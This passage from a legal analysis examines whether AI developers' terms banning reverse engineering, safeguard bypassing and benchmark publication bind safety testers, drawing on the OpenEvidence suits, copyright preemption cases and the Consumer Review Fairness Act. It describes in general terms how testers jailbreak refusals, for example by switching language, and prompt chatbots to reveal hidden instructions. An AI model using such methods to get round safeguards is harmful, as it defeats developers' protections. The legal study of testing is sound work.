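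The usual reply is that people may contract for secrecy. The Mondaq article quotes an appeals court as saying that contracting parties may limit their right to do things they were previously free to do. The federal act also lists breaking a duty to keep something secret among its improper means. Hrdy herself acknowledges, in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), that courts defer greatly to terms of use when deciding whether a company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

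Hrdy's answer depends on the kind of contract. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025), she writes that standard terms offered to the public are unlikely to put users under a duty of confidentiality, even if they are otherwise enforceable. That seems right, because a member of the public who opens a chatbot account isn't given a secret to guard, as an employee or business partner who signs a confidentiality agreement is. Promising not to reverse engineer the product doesn't oblige the user to keep information about it confidential.

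The argument that federal law takes priority is less secure, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act also provides that it does not displace state remedies for misappropriation. To accept it, a court would have to read this provision as preserving state remedies without letting states redefine lawful reverse engineering as misappropriation. Hrdy's narrower argument, that mass-market terms don't create a duty of secrecy, would protect most testers even if a court rejected that reading.

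Many safety tests do not raise the issue, because the tester takes no secret. A lab that measures how often a model gives harmful answers produces a new figure from its own work. Even if the developer has a confidential figure from internal tests, the federal act also treats independent derivation as lawful.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

A group of lawsuits over a medical chatbot came close to deciding whether prompting is reverse engineering. OpenEvidence lets the public ask its chatbot two questions a week for free and gives licensed medical professionals unlimited use. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor. According to Hrdy's account of the complaint, someone at Pathway used another person's medical identification number to get unlimited access, then used prompts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, which OpenEvidence called its "crown jewel". OpenEvidence's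 terms prohibited reverse engineering of its content, and its claims included breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets.

OpenEvidence brought similar claims against another competitor, Doximity, which then bought Pathway. The defendants argued that they had only asked the chatbot questions, as any member of the public could. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret and copyright claims, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. It kept the contract claims, which survived a motion to dismiss. Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the two companies settled in October 2026.

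In a separate suit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of sending more than 600 tailored questions to build a model that imitated OpenEvidence's own. It sued for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but did not allege theft of trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that this case also settled.

So the contract claim lasted longest, but no court gave a final ruling on what the terms prohibited. Henderson and Lemley observed that model creators had not sued over their terms. OpenEvidence is an exception, though it sued competitors that it accused of trying to copy its product. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a future court might call such prompts improper, especially where they break the terms of use, or might compare them to traditional reverse engineering.

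### From ordinary use to reverse engineering

Hrdy asked a conference panel in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panelists laughed. Within two years, OpenAI was accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's answers to develop a rival model, a technique known as distillation. Distillation is the closest AI equivalent of what World Programming did, since a company studies a product's outputs to build something that behaves like it. Safety testers usually have a different aim, but some of their methods reveal more than others about how a model works.

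| Test | What the tester learns | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | How often the model gives a certain kind of answer | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Red teaming | Which prompts defeat a refusal | Not covered | Arguable |
| Probing for hidden instructions or reasoning | Part of what produces the answer | Arguable | Probably covered |
| Examining or altering open weights | How the model works inside | Arguable | Covered, if the licence has a ban |

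Asking a model a set of test questions is ordinary use on a large scale. Any customer could send each of the prompts, and the score shows what the model does but not why. This is no more reverse engineering than timing how long ten kettles take to boil. Sending so many prompts may break a rule on automated access, but it does not change what the tester is trying to find out.

Red teaming is closer to reverse engineering because testers often form a theory about how a safeguard works and adjust their prompts to check it. Someone who discovers that a model refuses a request in English but answers it in another language has learned something about how the model works. The work still looks like a product test if the report gives only a success rate, but it looks more like reverse engineering if the tester maps which words trigger a filter and works out the rule behind it. Developers have a much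 simpler claim against most red teamers under the separate ban on bypassing safeguards.

Probing for hidden instructions differs because the tester wants something the developer wrote and chose not to show. The instructions direct the chatbot much as source code directs a computer, so even the narrow reading might cover an attempt to recover them. OpenAI's reference to "underlying components" strengthens its case. The case for covering hidden reasoning is slightly weaker because the model generates it afresh for each answer, but it also shows how the system reached a result. The best reason to distinguish *SAS* is that the tester may want to check the model's honesty rather than copy the model.

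Examining open weights is the clearest case of reverse engineering on the broad reading. The researcher traces how the model's parts turn an input into an output, and people in the field often call this work reverse engineering neural networks. On the narrow reading, the researcher can argue that the developer has already published the weights, so there is no hidden code to recover. Many open-weight licences expressly let users modify the model, and it would be hard to read such a licence as forbidding study. The researcher's claim to the European rights is also strongest here, because the model is on the researcher's own machine.

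Researchers have shown that a hosted model's answers can reveal some of its hidden parameters. Recovering those parameters would count as reverse engineering under almost any definition.

### The university lab under both readings

On the narrow reading, the university lab did not reverse engineer the model. It sent 20,000 prompts, counted 600 harmful answers and never tried to obtain any code. The developer would have to rely on other clauses.

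The outcome is less certain under the broad reading, but the lab should still win if it only asked the model a set of questions. The developer's best argument comes from the Oxford definition, which includes examining a product to determine its "operation". The developer would say that a safety test examines how the model operates, and that the definition treats building a similar product as typical but not essential. The lab can reply that it measured the results of the model's operation and did not try to determine how the model produced them. It also built no rival product, and the definition that SAS itself proposed included the aim of making a copy or an improved version.

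The wording of the ban could also help the lab. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid users to reverse engineer, decompile or discover the source code or underlying components of the service. A lab that reports a rate of 3 per cent has discovered neither. The developer could argue that the clause lists models among the components, so studying the model is enough to breach it. But every customer who compares two answers studies the model in that sense, and the clause can hardly forbid that.

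Most of these disputes would arise under California law, not the North Carolina law that the Fourth Circuit applied. North Carolina courts consult outside evidence only after they find a contract ambiguous, while California courts are readier to consider it when deciding whether the words can have the meaning a party proposes. The lab could show that AI developers routinely run question sets on their own and competitors' models, publish the scores, and call this work "evaluation". If the meaning were still unclear, the court could interpret the terms against the company that drafted them.

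The answer may differ between prompts. Suppose 50 of the 20,000 tried to make the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. Those 50 could breach the ban on reverse engineering even if the other 19,950, including 500 jailbreaks, did not, and their small number would not excuse the lab. The lab might reduce the risk by leaving them out, since it doesn't need the hidden instructions to calculate its score.

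The lab's later conduct could also change the analysis. *SAS* would be easy to distinguish if the lab only published the 3 per cent figure. But if the lab ran the same prompts through its own chatbot and adjusted that chatbot until the answers matched, it would be doing what World Programming did with the Learning Edition.

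## Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Even if a ban covers a tester's prompts or report, the tester can argue that federal copyright law overrides it. This defence, copyright preemption, is available because breach of contract is a state-law claim. Appeals courts have mostly rejected it when software sellers enforced bans on reverse engineering. It has been more successful since 2022 in disputes over copied text, but those rulings help a company that trains a rival model on a developer's outputs more than they help a safety tester.

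### Express and conflict preemption

Congress expressly preempted some state-law claims in section 301(a) of the Copyright Act of 1976 because it wanted a single national system of copyright. Until then, state law had protected unpublished works and federal law had protected published ones. The section preempts a claim if the work in dispute falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right the claimant asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute the work.

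A claim survives if it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a claim for infringement. Suppose a state let photographers sue anyone who knowingly copied their pictures. They would have to prove knowledge as well as copying, but the claim would still be about copying, so federal law would displace it. A claim against an assistant who sold pictures after promising to keep them secret would probably survive because it is also about a breach of confidence.

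Express preemption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect. A plain list of telephone numbers is not original enough for copyright protection, but most courts still treat it as within copyright's subject matter. Otherwise a state could grant a monopoly that Congress had refused. Henderson and Lemley point out that this matters for AI because models and their outputs may have no copyright protection.

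Conflict preemption applies when enforcing a state-law claim would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, whether or not the state-law right is equivalent to a right under copyright. The Supreme Court has offered no formula for deciding when this happens and treats it as a matter of judgment. A contract claim might therefore survive express preemption because it requires an agreement, but fail under conflict preemption because the contract restricts something Congress meant to leave free.

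### Software sellers' victories

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law itself allows some reverse engineering. Accolade wanted to make games for Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers disassembled the code of three Sega game cartridges, worked out what the console required, and wrote their own games to meet those requirements. Disassembly involved copying Sega's code, but the court held that the copying was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. Accolade had not promised not to disassemble the code, so the court did not decide whether a customer can give up this freedom by contract.

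*Vault v. Quaid* (1988) is the best software precedent for a tester. Vault sold floppy disks designed to prevent copying, and Quaid sold a program that defeated the protection. Vault's shrink-wrap licence banned decompiling and disassembly, and a Louisiana statute expressly allowed such bans. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, held that copyright law preempted this part of the statute, because Congress had given the owner of a copy of a program the right to copy and adapt it where necessary to use it. The licence depended on the statute, so Vault could not enforce its ban.

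Later courts have read *Vault* as a decision about a state statute, not about contracts in general. It would therefore be hard to use against Virginia's UCITA, which doesn't specifically authorise bans on reverse engineering. The federal right in *Vault* also belongs to the "owner" of a copy. Most software customers are only licensees under *Vernor v. Autodesk*, and someone who sends prompts to a hosted model has no copy at all.

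Sellers' main argument against express preemption comes from the Seventh Circuit's decision in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). The court reasoned that a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone, so a "simple two-party contract" is not equivalent to copyright. ProCD could therefore use its licence to restrict the resale of telephone listings, even though the court assumed that copyright did not protect them.

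On this reasoning, the agreement itself is always an extra element, so express preemption would almost never defeat a contract claim. The judges declined, however, to rule that every contract escapes preemption. Henderson and Lemley add that the court never ruled on conflict preemption, although the parties had argued it. Courts that follow *ProCD* on express preemption could therefore still find that a licence conflicts with copyright law.

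In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, enforced a ban on reverse engineering in a shrink-wrap licence. Harold Bowers sold add-on tools for a computer-aided design program. Baystate, a competitor, obtained a copy and three months later released a product with many of the same features. The majority held that people may sign away freedoms that copyright law leaves them, including the freedom to reverse engineer as fair use. It treated *Vault* as different because that case concerned a state statute.

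Judge Dyk dissented on this point. He accepted that parties can negotiate away fair use, but said a shrink-wrap licence involves no negotiation. He imagined a state law that let a seller abolish fair use by putting a black dot on the package. Federal law would plainly override that law, and he saw no real difference if the seller printed a standard licence instead of a dot. This is a good answer to *ProCD* because, although a contract binds only its parties, a seller who makes the same contract with every customer leaves nobody able to get the product lawfully without giving up the same freedom.

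*Davidson v. Jung* (2005) is a worse precedent for testers because the defendants were volunteers. They had clicked to accept terms that banned reverse engineering, but they reverse engineered Blizzard's games and wrote a free server program that let people play each other without Blizzard's online service. The Eighth Circuit, which covers much of the Midwest, considered conflict preemption and held that the volunteers had validly given up any right to reverse engineer. The court's reasoning did not depend on their having built a substitute for Blizzard's service, though a safety lab can point out that difference.

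### Later cases about copied text

Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act preempted the claim. Henderson and Lemley quote the court's conclusion that Genius was asserting a right "coextensive with an exclusive right" under the Act, in this case control over copying and adaptation. The decision was a summary order, which does not bind later panels. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2023.

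Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on conflict preemption instead in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024). Bright Data, which Meta had also sued, collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X's terms banned such scraping, but they also said that users owned their posts and gave X only a non-exclusive licence.

Judge Alsup treated access to X's computers separately from the copying and sale of posts. The access claims failed at first because X had not properly alleged any resulting damage. The copying claims failed because they conflicted with copyright law in three ways:

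- **The rights of copyright owners.** Users had licensed their posts to X so that X could share them and let others do the same. X was trying to exclude people from material it did not own.
- **Fair use.** The law lets anyone make fair use of a protected work without permission or payment. Under X's terms, they would need X's permission and would have to pay for it.
- **The public domain.** X would gain control over material that Congress had left unprotected, such as user names, likes and short comments.

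Alsup distinguished a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies from "a massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He also accepted that a state-law claim can survive if it protects an interest outside the scope of copyright, such as users' privacy. X could not use that exception because it was protecting its own sales of data.

The law firm Skadden (2024) called the decision arguably a significant departure from years of cases about extra elements. Rub, a law professor, welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), arguing that contracts should not undercut federal policy. He also noted that by relying on conflict preemption, the court avoided a series of Ninth Circuit decisions that had rejected express preemption as a defence to contract claims. Alsup acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not yet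 ruled on conflict preemption, and a district judge's order does not bind other judges.

### Access claims and the Reddit ruling

X tried again, alleging in more detail that scrapers forced it to buy 10 to 20 per cent more server capacity, at a cost of more than $100 million a year. In a second order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, from November 2024, Alsup held that these allegations were enough for a claim of trespass to X's servers. McCarthy (2025), in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, reports that Alsup also allowed the contract claim over access but again rejected the one over copying. MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024) gives the same account.

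The following April, Alsup largely refused to dismiss Bright Data's counterclaims that X's terms helped create an illegal monopoly, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). But the revived access claims may matter more to X. McCarthy points out that a company usually needs only one successful legal theory to get a court order against scraping. A defendant that defeats a claim over copying can therefore still be ordered to stop if it loses a claim over access.

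In March 2026 another judge in the same district, Trina Thompson, ruled more favourably for website owners. Reddit had sued Anthropic in a California state court for allegedly scraping its forums to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's contract and other state-law claims were really copyright claims. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) reports that Thompson held that Reddit's content was within the subject matter of copyright, but that each claim had an extra element. For example, Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use imposed obligations beyond those of copyright law. She sent the case back to the state court.

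The ruling carries less weight than its language suggests. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that it decided where the case would be heard, not who should win, and that any doubt counted against Anthropic because it had moved the case to federal court. Thompson applied the test for express preemption, so her ruling should not stop Anthropic from raising conflict preemption as a defence in the state court.

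A similar attempt had failed in a dispute over open-source software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio to enforce a licence that required the company to release source code. According to *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024), the group sought an order to release the code, a remedy almost unheard of in copyright law, and the federal court sent the case back to state court.

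These procedural rulings could affect AI testers because Anthropic's consumer terms send disputes to the courts of San Francisco, and the Reddit case returned to the state court there. A state judge must apply federal copyright law but does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of it. If Anthropic sued a tester, it would also have to defend its standard terms against much the same argument it made against Reddit's terms.

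### The split between the appeals courts

The Sixth Circuit, like the Second, accepts that copyright law can preempt a contract claim. In *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001), it allowed a claim based on a promise to pay for an advertising idea, but said that a claim based only on a promise not to copy or distribute a work would be preempted.

| Federal appeals court | Main decision | Position on contract claims |
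|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | *ML Genius* (2022) | Preempted if they only control copying or adaptation |
| Fifth Circuit | *Vault* (1988) | A state statute authorising bans on decompiling was preempted |
| Sixth Circuit | *Wrench* (2001) | Preempted if the promise is only not to copy or distribute; a promise to pay survives |
| Seventh Circuit | *ProCD* (1996) | Generally survive express preemption |
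| Eighth Circuit | *Davidson* (2005) | A ban on reverse engineering survived conflict preemption |
| Ninth Circuit | Several | Have often survived express preemption; conflict preemption was undecided when Alsup ruled |
| Federal Circuit | *Bowers* (2003) | A shrink-wrap ban on reverse engineering survived |

Scholars have classified the Ninth Circuit differently. In 2017, Rub counted it among the courts that generally let contract claims proceed, along with the Fifth, Seventh, Eleventh and Federal Circuits. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley wrote that it had "perhaps" joined the Second and Sixth in rejecting *ProCD*. Rub's classification seems safer for express preemption, given the decisions he describes and the later Reddit ruling. The Ninth Circuit's position on conflict preemption is harder to predict. In an earlier scraping case, it warned that letting social media companies decide who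 may use public data could create "information monopolies", a phrase that Alsup quoted.

A choice-of-law clause cannot remove this uncertainty. It selects only state law, so the court that hears the case may matter more than the state law named in the terms.

### Copyright in outputs and weights

Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably have no copyright in the two things their users can reach: a model's outputs and, if released, its weights. If so, a developer may use a contract to get the control that copyright does not give it.

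The argument is strongest for outputs. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions to a commissioned artist. Someone who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style chooses the subject and the style, but the system determines the rhymes and the words. The user might own copyright in a sufficiently creative prompt, or in a work that arranges or substantially changes the output, but neither would make the developer the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, confirmed that an author must be human.

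Henderson and Lemley extend the argument to model weights. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Weights are also functional, and copyright does not protect a process or a method of operation.

The best argument that copyright protects weights is that it protects object code, which is also unreadable and also makes a machine work. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of source code that people wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could still argue that its choices of data, design and adjustments show enough human creativity, especially where it edited the model to produce a particular behaviour. The argument against protecting weights is less secure than the one about outputs because it relies on an analogy to Copyright Office guidance written for a different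 kind of material.

A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data and describe the weights as a compressed version of that selection. Henderson and Lemley note that this would be risky, because authors who sue AI companies also argue that models contain copies of their works. Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether models contain such copies. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model's weights did not store copies of its training pictures. A regional court in Munich held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they had memorised. Neither case decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights.

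The software that runs a model is the part most likely to have copyright protection, but it is often simple, and someone who downloads the weights can usually run them with another program.

### Bans on training rival models

Henderson and Lemley think that bans on using outputs to train competing models are the terms most at risk of being overridden. They see a close parallel with *ML Genius*, in which Genius tried to control what Google did with lyrics that Genius did not own. A developer that imposes such a ban is likewise trying to control whether a competitor copies and learns from answers the developer does not own. The developer's position may be even weaker if the developer tells users that they own the output, as OpenAI does.

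Henderson and Lemley also see all three of Alsup's grounds in these bans. The developer controls material that copyright leaves free, takes back rights it told users they had, and prevents competitors from relying on fair use. They find the bans hard to justify because AI companies themselves rely on fair use when they train on other people's work. A developer that sued for copyright infringement instead could face another defence, copyright misuse, which stops owners from using a copyright to gain control that the law did not give them.

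The comparison with X is weaker than they suggest. X was overriding the wishes of third parties, the users who owned the posts, whereas a model's output belongs to the same user who accepted the ban. The posts were also already public, but a model generates an answer only after a customer asks for one. A developer can therefore present its ban as a condition of using an expensive service. The Reddit ruling supports that approach because Thompson treated limits on the purpose of access as different from copyright.

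A developer might also argue that text without a human author is outside copyright's subject matter, so section 301(a) cannot apply. Henderson and Lemley found some support for this in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding*, a 2004 Eleventh Circuit decision about ideas, but they consider the decision inconsistent with the statute and hope courts will ignore it. Even if section 301(a) did not apply, conflict preemption would remain available.

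The fair-use argument is uncertain too. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit ruled against a defunct legal research start-up over its use of content from Westlaw, a legal database. The court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Human editors wrote the disputed Westlaw material, so the decision may not say much about answers that nobody owns.

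### Why safety testers gain less

A ban on training rival models restricts something close to copying or adaptation, because companies that train them need to copy the developer's outputs in bulk. Most clauses that affect safety testers restrict other conduct, such as asking a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions or trying to get round a refusal. Copyright law doesn't give owners an exclusive right to do these things. Express preemption is therefore unlikely to defeat bans on reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards, even in the Second Circuit.

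Conflict preemption gives the tester a better argument against the ban on reverse engineering. Copyright law deliberately leaves ideas and methods free to use, and *Sega* treated copying as fair use when it was necessary to reach them. The tester could argue that a standard contract accepted by millions of people should not take away that freedom. But *Bowers* and *Davidson* rejected much the same argument about programs delivered to users. Those users at least had a recognised fair-use right to give up, which someone prompting a hosted model does not have.

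A ban on bypassing safeguards is even harder to challenge. Henderson and Lemley think that "responsible use" terms, such as bans on impersonation or malicious code, are more likely to survive than restrictions on competition. These terms protect the public or the developer from harm. A court could treat that purpose as an extra element, and it resembles the privacy interest that Alsup was willing to protect. In Henderson and Lemley's example, a group uses ChatGPT to run a disinformation campaign. The group copies the model's text to social media, but OpenAI would be suing over the campaign's purpose and the resulting harm.

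Henderson and Lemley's distinction between competition and safety does not settle what happens to a good-faith tester. A ban on jailbreaks looks like a safety term when a developer enforces it against criminals, but enforcing it against researchers can keep embarrassing faults hidden. Henderson and Lemley would not protect a responsible-use term that only disguised a commercial restriction, and a tester could similarly argue that the developer is protecting its reputation rather than the public. The tester would need good evidence, for example that the developer allowed friendly testers to use the same prompts. Even then, a court might prefer to reject the term on public policy grounds, because protecting a company's reputation has little to do with copyright.

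Preemption helps researchers more if they download an open-weight model, because a licence that forbids copying or modifying the weights restricts nearly the same acts as a copyright owner's exclusive rights. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can sue for infringement and the researcher can argue fair use. If it doesn't, the developer has only a contract claim, which the Second Circuit's approach would probably preempt, though courts that follow *ProCD* might still enforce the licence. A licence that allows only non-commercial use is more likely to survive preemption, because it resembles a promise to pay for commercial use.

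### The university lab's prompts, answers and percentage

If the terms forbade the university lab from sending its 20,000 prompts, the lab would probably fail to persuade a court that copyright law preempts the ban, because the dispute would be about access to the developer's computers. The lab would do better to argue that its access caused no harm. X alleged a costly strain on its servers, but the lab paid the developer's price for each prompt.

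Suppose the lab publishes all 600 harmful answers in an appendix, and the developer sues under its ban on publishing benchmarks without consent. The developer probably has no copyright in the answers. Insofar as the claim concerns reproducing and distributing them, the Second Circuit's reasoning in *ML Genius* would favour the lab, but a court that follows *ProCD* would probably treat the lab's agreement as an extra element. In California, the lab could also cite *X Corp.* to argue that a standard contract should not take uncopyrightable text out of public use.

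The developer would have a stronger claim over any answers that contained usable instructions for a weapon. It could argue that it wanted to prevent harm rather than control copying, and a court would be more likely to treat the ban as a responsible-use term. The developer might also own the copyright in other material in the appendix. If some of the lab's prompts extracted hidden instructions that the developer's staff had written, printing those instructions in full could lead to an ordinary infringement claim. The lab would then have to rely on fair use, which favours short quotations for criticism over reproducing the whole text.

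The published rate of 3 per cent is different because it is the lab's own figure, not a copy of anything the developer produced. A promise not to disclose it is more like a promise of confidentiality than a copyright owner's right to control copies, so a claim for breaking that promise would probably survive express preemption everywhere.

The lab's remaining argument is conflict preemption. Copyright law lets anyone use facts, and Alsup objected to standard terms that would take unprotected information out of the public domain. But Bright Data collected information that was already public, while nobody knew the failure rate until the lab measured it. Copyright law does not guarantee that facts will be disclosed, and companies routinely use contracts to keep them confidential. The lab could answer that those contracts are usually negotiated, unlike terms offered to the whole public. That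 reasonably extends Alsup's argument, but it goes well beyond what he decided.

A court could therefore protect the lab's right to print the 600 answers and still hold it liable for publishing the percentage. This would be odd, since the answers are potentially more dangerous and the percentage is more useful to the public. The result follows from using copyright law to judge a restriction that has little to do with copying.

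## Bans on publishing benchmark results

Copyright law probably does not stop the developer from suing the university lab for publishing its 3 per cent figure, so the lab needs another argument that the ban is unenforceable. Federal and California statutes protect some people's reviews from standard contract terms, but they help individuals and consumers much more than institutions. Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that harms the public. Some software sellers have replaced their bans with conditional permission to publish.

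### How a database test led to the DeWitt clause

David DeWitt's group at Wisconsin began work on its benchmark in 1981, mainly to measure DIRECT, its own experimental database machine, but the results for commercial products attracted far more attention. On most queries that selected records from a table, Oracle's database was about five times slower than two rivals, INGRES and the IDM 500. In one test that combined two tables without an index, Oracle and the IDM 500 each took more than five hours, while the commercial version of INGRES took about two minutes. The group also reported that DIRECT did badly.

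DeWitt thinks the benchmark became popular mainly because it impartially measured real products and named them. Sellers responded with new figures at each release, in what he calls "benchmark wars". To avoid another war, the researchers tested only one system with each of their next two benchmarks, and sellers ignored the results. DeWitt later called this caution a mistake.

Oracle also responded with the first DeWitt clause. *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) lists Microsoft and Sybase among the other major database companies with such terms. Microsoft's licence for its SQL Server database prohibited disclosing benchmark results "to any third party" without prior written approval. Read literally, that wording would stop a researcher from publishing the results or even emailing them to a colleague at another university. Brent Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause* quotes a later SQL Server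 licence with much the same requirement.

Researchers adapted by hiding the products' names. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, blame the clause for the many papers that compare unnamed systems under labels such as "DBMS-X". Such a paper can show that one technique is faster than another, but buyers can't use it to choose a product, and it doesn't put pressure on a particular seller to improve.

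### Fair comparisons and the seller's veto

The Wisconsin benchmark had rules to prevent the set-up errors that sellers complain about. For example, the test tables had to be at least five times larger than the memory set aside for them, and testers had to average the times of several equivalent queries.

Sellers also argue that requiring reviewers to ask for consent makes reviews more accurate, because the reviewers will receive the latest software and documentation instead of reviewing an old version, according to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003).

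Critics reply that the clauses also suppress sound work. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* calls them a major impediment to database research. *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database*, an article by the software company Cube, says some people don't run a test if they know they can't publish the results.

The critics have the better argument, because a seller can deal with unfair tests without a veto. It could require testers to describe their set-up, tell the seller which version they used, or give it time to reply.

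### The New York case against Network Associates

The best-known ruling on a benchmark ban concerned Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software. On many of its disks, and on its download page, the company printed a notice that installing the software meant accepting the licence agreement in the box. The notice then listed three "other rules and regulations":

- The customer could not rent, lend or lease the product.
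- The customer could not disclose the result of any benchmark test to a third party without the company's prior written approval.
- The customer could not publish reviews of the product without the company's prior consent.

In July 1999 an online magazine, Network World Fusion, published a comparative review of six firewalls, including Network Associates' Gauntlet. The magazine had apparently asked the company for permission to review Gauntlet and been refused. After Gauntlet did poorly, Network Associates protested and quoted the notice. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated and sued the company under state laws against deceptive business practices and repeated fraud or illegality.

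Justice Marilyn Shafer, a trial judge in Manhattan, ruled mostly for the state in January 2003. FindLaw's copy of *People v. Network Associates, Inc.* shows that her reasoning depended on a mismatch between the list of "rules and regulations" and the licence in the box. The licence contained no ban on reviews or benchmarks, and its merger clause made it the entire agreement between the parties. The judge accepted that the plain meaning of "rules and regulations" was the three items in the list. But a customer who followed the instructions and read the licence would find no such restrictions there, and might reasonably conclude that a law or some outside body had imposed them.

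The notice was therefore deceptive. The state had to prove only that the notice had the capacity to deceive, not that it had misled any customer or deterred any review.

The judge permanently barred the company from distributing software with that notice. She also barred it from including any language restricting the publication of tests and reviews unless it told the attorney general at least 30 days beforehand. The company had to provide a sworn count of the copies it had sold with the notice. Spitzer had asked for a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but the judge postponed her decision on the penalty until she had the count.

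The ruling did not void benchmark bans in general. Under the order, Network Associates could still introduce a new ban if it gave the required warning. The company also submitted other sellers' licences to show that such clauses were normal in the industry, and the judge did not condemn them. She called the company's wording "not merely unenforceable" but, as Princeton CITP points out, did not explain why it was unenforceable. The reason was probably that the merger clause kept the notice out of the contract. Spitzer took a broader view than the court, objecting in a statement quoted in CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban* that such clauses hinder academics as well as consumers.

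An AI developer can avoid this problem by putting its benchmark ban in the terms that users accept, or in a policy that those terms expressly incorporate. The case would help a tester more if the ban appeared only on a help page that presented it as a legal requirement. Even then, courts outside New York need not follow the decision, because a trial court made it under New York law.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

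In December 2016 the US Congress enacted a more general protection, the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*. The Act voids any term in a form contract that prohibits or restricts an individual's "covered communication", or imposes a penalty or fee for one. A covered communication is a written, spoken or pictorial review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of the other party's goods, services or conduct. A published measurement of how often a model gives harmful answers is a performance assessment in the ordinary sense, and the Act doesn't require a review to be short or amateur.

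A form contract is a set of standardised terms that a seller uses in the course of selling or leasing its goods or services, and imposes on an individual who has no meaningful opportunity to negotiate them. The Act excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors. A paid chatbot subscription on standard terms fits this definition well. A free account is a less certain fit, because the developer could argue that it isn't selling that user anything.

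#### Researchers, universities and companies

Both definitions refer to an "individual", which in American statutes usually means a human being rather than an organisation. ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms* concludes that the Act probably doesn't cover contracts between businesses. So a university or testing company that holds the account in its own name would not qualify.

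A researcher who pays for an account in their own name has a much better claim, even if they use it for work. The Act's title mentions consumers, but its definitions don't require the individual to be buying for personal or household purposes. The researcher could argue that Congress chose the word "individual" and defined the protected communications broadly. That seems stronger than the argument a developer could make, that Congress was thinking of restaurant customers and hotel guests.

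If a researcher signs up on a university's behalf without authority, the university isn't bound. The developer could sue the researcher personally, but it would then have to rely on a standard contract with an individual, and the researcher could invoke the Act against a ban on publishing.

#### What the Act leaves unprotected

A form contract may still prohibit disclosing trade secrets, or privileged or confidential commercial information obtained from someone. This exception should not cover the 3 per cent figure, because the lab calculated it and didn't obtain it from the developer. It is more likely to cover hidden instructions extracted from a chatbot.

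The Act also allows terms that forbid disclosing unlawful content or harmful computer code, and it preserves defamation claims and legal duties of confidentiality. Another exception refers to a list of objectionable material that a business may remove from its own website, including abusive, sexually explicit and clearly false or misleading content. The reference is clumsily worded, and a developer might use it to defend a ban on publishing some of the 600 harmful answers. Under this Act, unlike under copyright preemption, publication of the percentage is therefore easier to protect than publication of the answers.

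The Act does not directly address testing. A tester could argue that a ban on jailbreaking "restricts the ability" to publish an assessment, because it prevents the test that the assessment would report. A court would probably reject this argument, because almost any limit on using a product also limits what a reviewer can find out. An individual might therefore be free to publish the score but still be liable for running the prompts that produced it.

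#### Who enforces it

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, can enforce the Act in the same way as its own rules on unfair or deceptive practices. State attorneys general and other authorized state consumer-protection officials can sue on behalf of their residents. Offering a form contract with a prohibited term is itself unlawful, so officials can act before a developer threatens a reviewer.

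The Act doesn't expressly let reviewers sue. An individual tester would mainly use it as a defence, because a developer can't win damages for breach of a void term. It could also help testers whose contracts don't ban benchmarking. If Anthropic tried to use its consumer clause on "reputational harms" against an individual's published review, the individual could argue that the Act voids the clause as far as it restricts reviews.

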